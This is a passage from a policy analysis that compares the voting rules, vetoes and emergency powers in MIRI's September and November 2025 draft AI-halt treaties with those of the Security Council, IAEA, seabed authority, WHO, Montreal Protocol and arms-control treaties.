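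The Executive Council is structured like the UN Security Council, with ten elected members and the same five permanent members, although the September notes describe it as modelled on the IAEA.

The important difference from the Security Council is the veto. A Council decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can block a non-procedural decision by voting against it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives the permanent members no such power.

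Absence also has a different effect under the September draft than in the Security Council. Under the draft's quorum rule, members can block a decision by staying away. The Security Council needs nine votes no matter how many members attend. In 1950 the Soviet Union could not veto resolutions to defend South Korea because it was boycotting the Council's meetings.

The permanent members of the UN Security Council accept majority votes on the IAEA's Board, where Russia and China have no veto, as the 2025 vote on Iran showed. But a vote there leads to a report to the Security Council, where they can use their veto. The September draft's council could require a country to give up its AI hardware, and that country would have no second body where it could block the decision.

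When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 Iran deal, it created a "snapback" procedure in which a veto would help enforcement rather than block it. Any party to the deal could report a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China disputed their legal force.

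The MIRI notes cite the Iran deal but do not mention this feature, which is a precedent for keeping an emergency training limit in force until both governments vote to end it. The dispute over Iran shows the weakness of the idea, since a government that loses this way may refuse to accept the result.

### Two emergency powers the drafts do not cite

The closest precedent for the Director-General's thirty-day power comes from deep-sea mining, which the International Seabed Authority regulates beyond national jurisdiction under the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Article 162 lets the Authority's 36-member council issue emergency orders, including suspensions of operations, to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Article 161 originally required a three-quarters majority for such an order, which could last at most 30 days unless the council confirmed it by consensus.

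This is very similar to the November draft, in which an emergency limit also needs consensus after thirty days. Neither MIRI draft cites it in the notes on that power, and the compute cap treaty has no comparable power.

Industrial countries disliked the seabed rules, partly because other states could outvote them, and most joined only after a 1994 agreement changed the voting. If the council cannot reach consensus, emergency orders now need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority within any of several groups of states can block them. Three of the groups have only four members each, so three countries in any one of them can block an order: major consumers of the minerals, major investors in seabed mining and major exporters. The 1994 agreement also set aside the whole subparagraph that contained the 30-day limit, so on a literal reading, emergency orders no longer expire automatically.

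The authority's exploration rules are another useful model. They let its Secretary-General take temporary measures for up to 90 days while the council decides. That is three times as long as the MIRI drafts allow, and it would give two governments more time to agree on a new limit.

A seabed order is easier to justify than a pause order, because the authority would be stopping a contractor it had licensed in an area no country owns, whereas an AI agency would be stopping a company on a government's own territory. The seabed power is largely untested, since commercial mining had not begun by 2025. The United States never joined the convention, and in 2025 a Canadian company applied to the US government for permission to mine in international waters. An AI treaty would have the same problem if a non-member offered to host training runs that the treaty's members had banned.

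Under the International Health Regulations, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can act even more independently in declaring a public health emergency of international concern. The Director-General must consult an expert committee but does not have to follow its advice. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee's members had opposed it by nine to six.

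The declaration leads only to temporary recommendations, which the regulations define as non-binding advice. The recommendations expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many governments restricted travel despite WHO advice. Amendments adopted in 2024 added a more serious category, the "pandemic emergency", but left the recommendations non-binding. These rules show that states will let an international official act alone and quickly, but they do not show that states will comply with the official's decisions. The notes on the MIRI drafts' emergency power do not cite these rules either.

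| Body | Members | Votes needed | States that can block alone | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 35 | Majority of those voting | None | Withdrawal of its help, referral to the Security Council |
| Chemical weapons council | 41 | Two-thirds | None | Referral to the UN |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine | Five | Binding sanctions or force |
| US-Russian commissions | 2 | Both | Either | Agreed interpretation of the treaty |
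| Seabed council | 36 | Two-thirds, if no group objects | None, but three can together | Suspension of mining |
| September 2025 MIRI draft | 15 | Majority | None | Loss of AI hardware |
| November 2025 MIRI draft | 2 | Both | Either | Loss of AI hardware |

In these institutions, powerful countries have mostly accepted majority votes where losing would do them little harm. Where a council has stronger powers, they have wanted a way to block its decisions. The September draft combines majority voting with strong powers, which none of the bodies it cites does. The November draft follows the usual pattern, but this lets a single government block the council.

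### Limits set as numbers

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an exception to this pattern. Its members can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote, as long as those in favor include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The new limits then bind every member, including those that voted against them. Members have always reached consensus instead, perhaps partly because the others can outvote a member that holds out.

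Scher mentioned the protocol in his talk, but the MIRI drafts cite it only as an example of a treaty that led the United States to change its domestic law. Its voting rule would be a better model for lowering a training limit than those the drafts cite. Under a similar rule, a majority of AI powers and a majority of other members could approve a lower limit, and neither the United States nor China could block it alone. However, changes to the protocol take effect about six months after members receive notice, so an AI treaty would still need an emergency power. Companies had also developed substitutes for many of the banned chemicals, but nobody has a substitute for superintelligence that would satisfy those trying to build it.

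The drafters cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for the ceiling. It shows that rivals can agree on a numerical limit, but it did not formally take effect until 1990, largely because the United States doubted that it could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. Inspectors would face a similar problem in measuring how much computation a data centre has used.

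The drafters' other example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap existing warships. It is a precedent for setting a ceiling below what countries have already built. It also shows how such an agreement can end. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits expired two years later. A country that left the naval treaty could keep its shipyards, whereas the MIRI drafts would make a departing country give up its chip clusters.

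### Whether these models suit AI

Wasil and colleagues think a US-Chinese agreement could borrow from START, while a broader one could reserve seats or extra votes for the leading AI countries. They warn that requiring consensus among many states leads to gridlock, and that an agreement between two states can collapse when relations between them break down. Neither problem has an obvious solution in the treaties they studied.

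The nuclear comparison is weakest on how many failures a treaty can tolerate. Scher and colleagues credit the NPT with limiting the number of nuclear states, though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. Most people would call that a reasonable record for a nuclear treaty, but an AI treaty with the same record would have failed four times by the MIRI drafters' standard, because they think one superintelligence could kill everyone.

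A halt to AI training may also have to take effect within hours, whereas the IAEA often has months or years to investigate because enriching uranium and building a bomb take time. The agreements that Wasil and colleagues studied have struggled to keep up with much slower changes in technology. Wasil and colleagues recommend giving an AI agency strong technical staff who can recognise a breakthrough and judge what it means for the rules.

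An agency that only polices others might struggle to attract the right staff. Wasil and colleagues quote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which predicted that purely policing work would attract the wrong recruits. The IAEA also promotes nuclear power, and the OPCW supports peaceful chemistry, so their staff can do constructive work and their members have a reason to stay. The September draft lets governments fund safety research through its agency. The November draft's technical body would develop better verification methods, but most of its work would be finding and stopping other people's AI projects.
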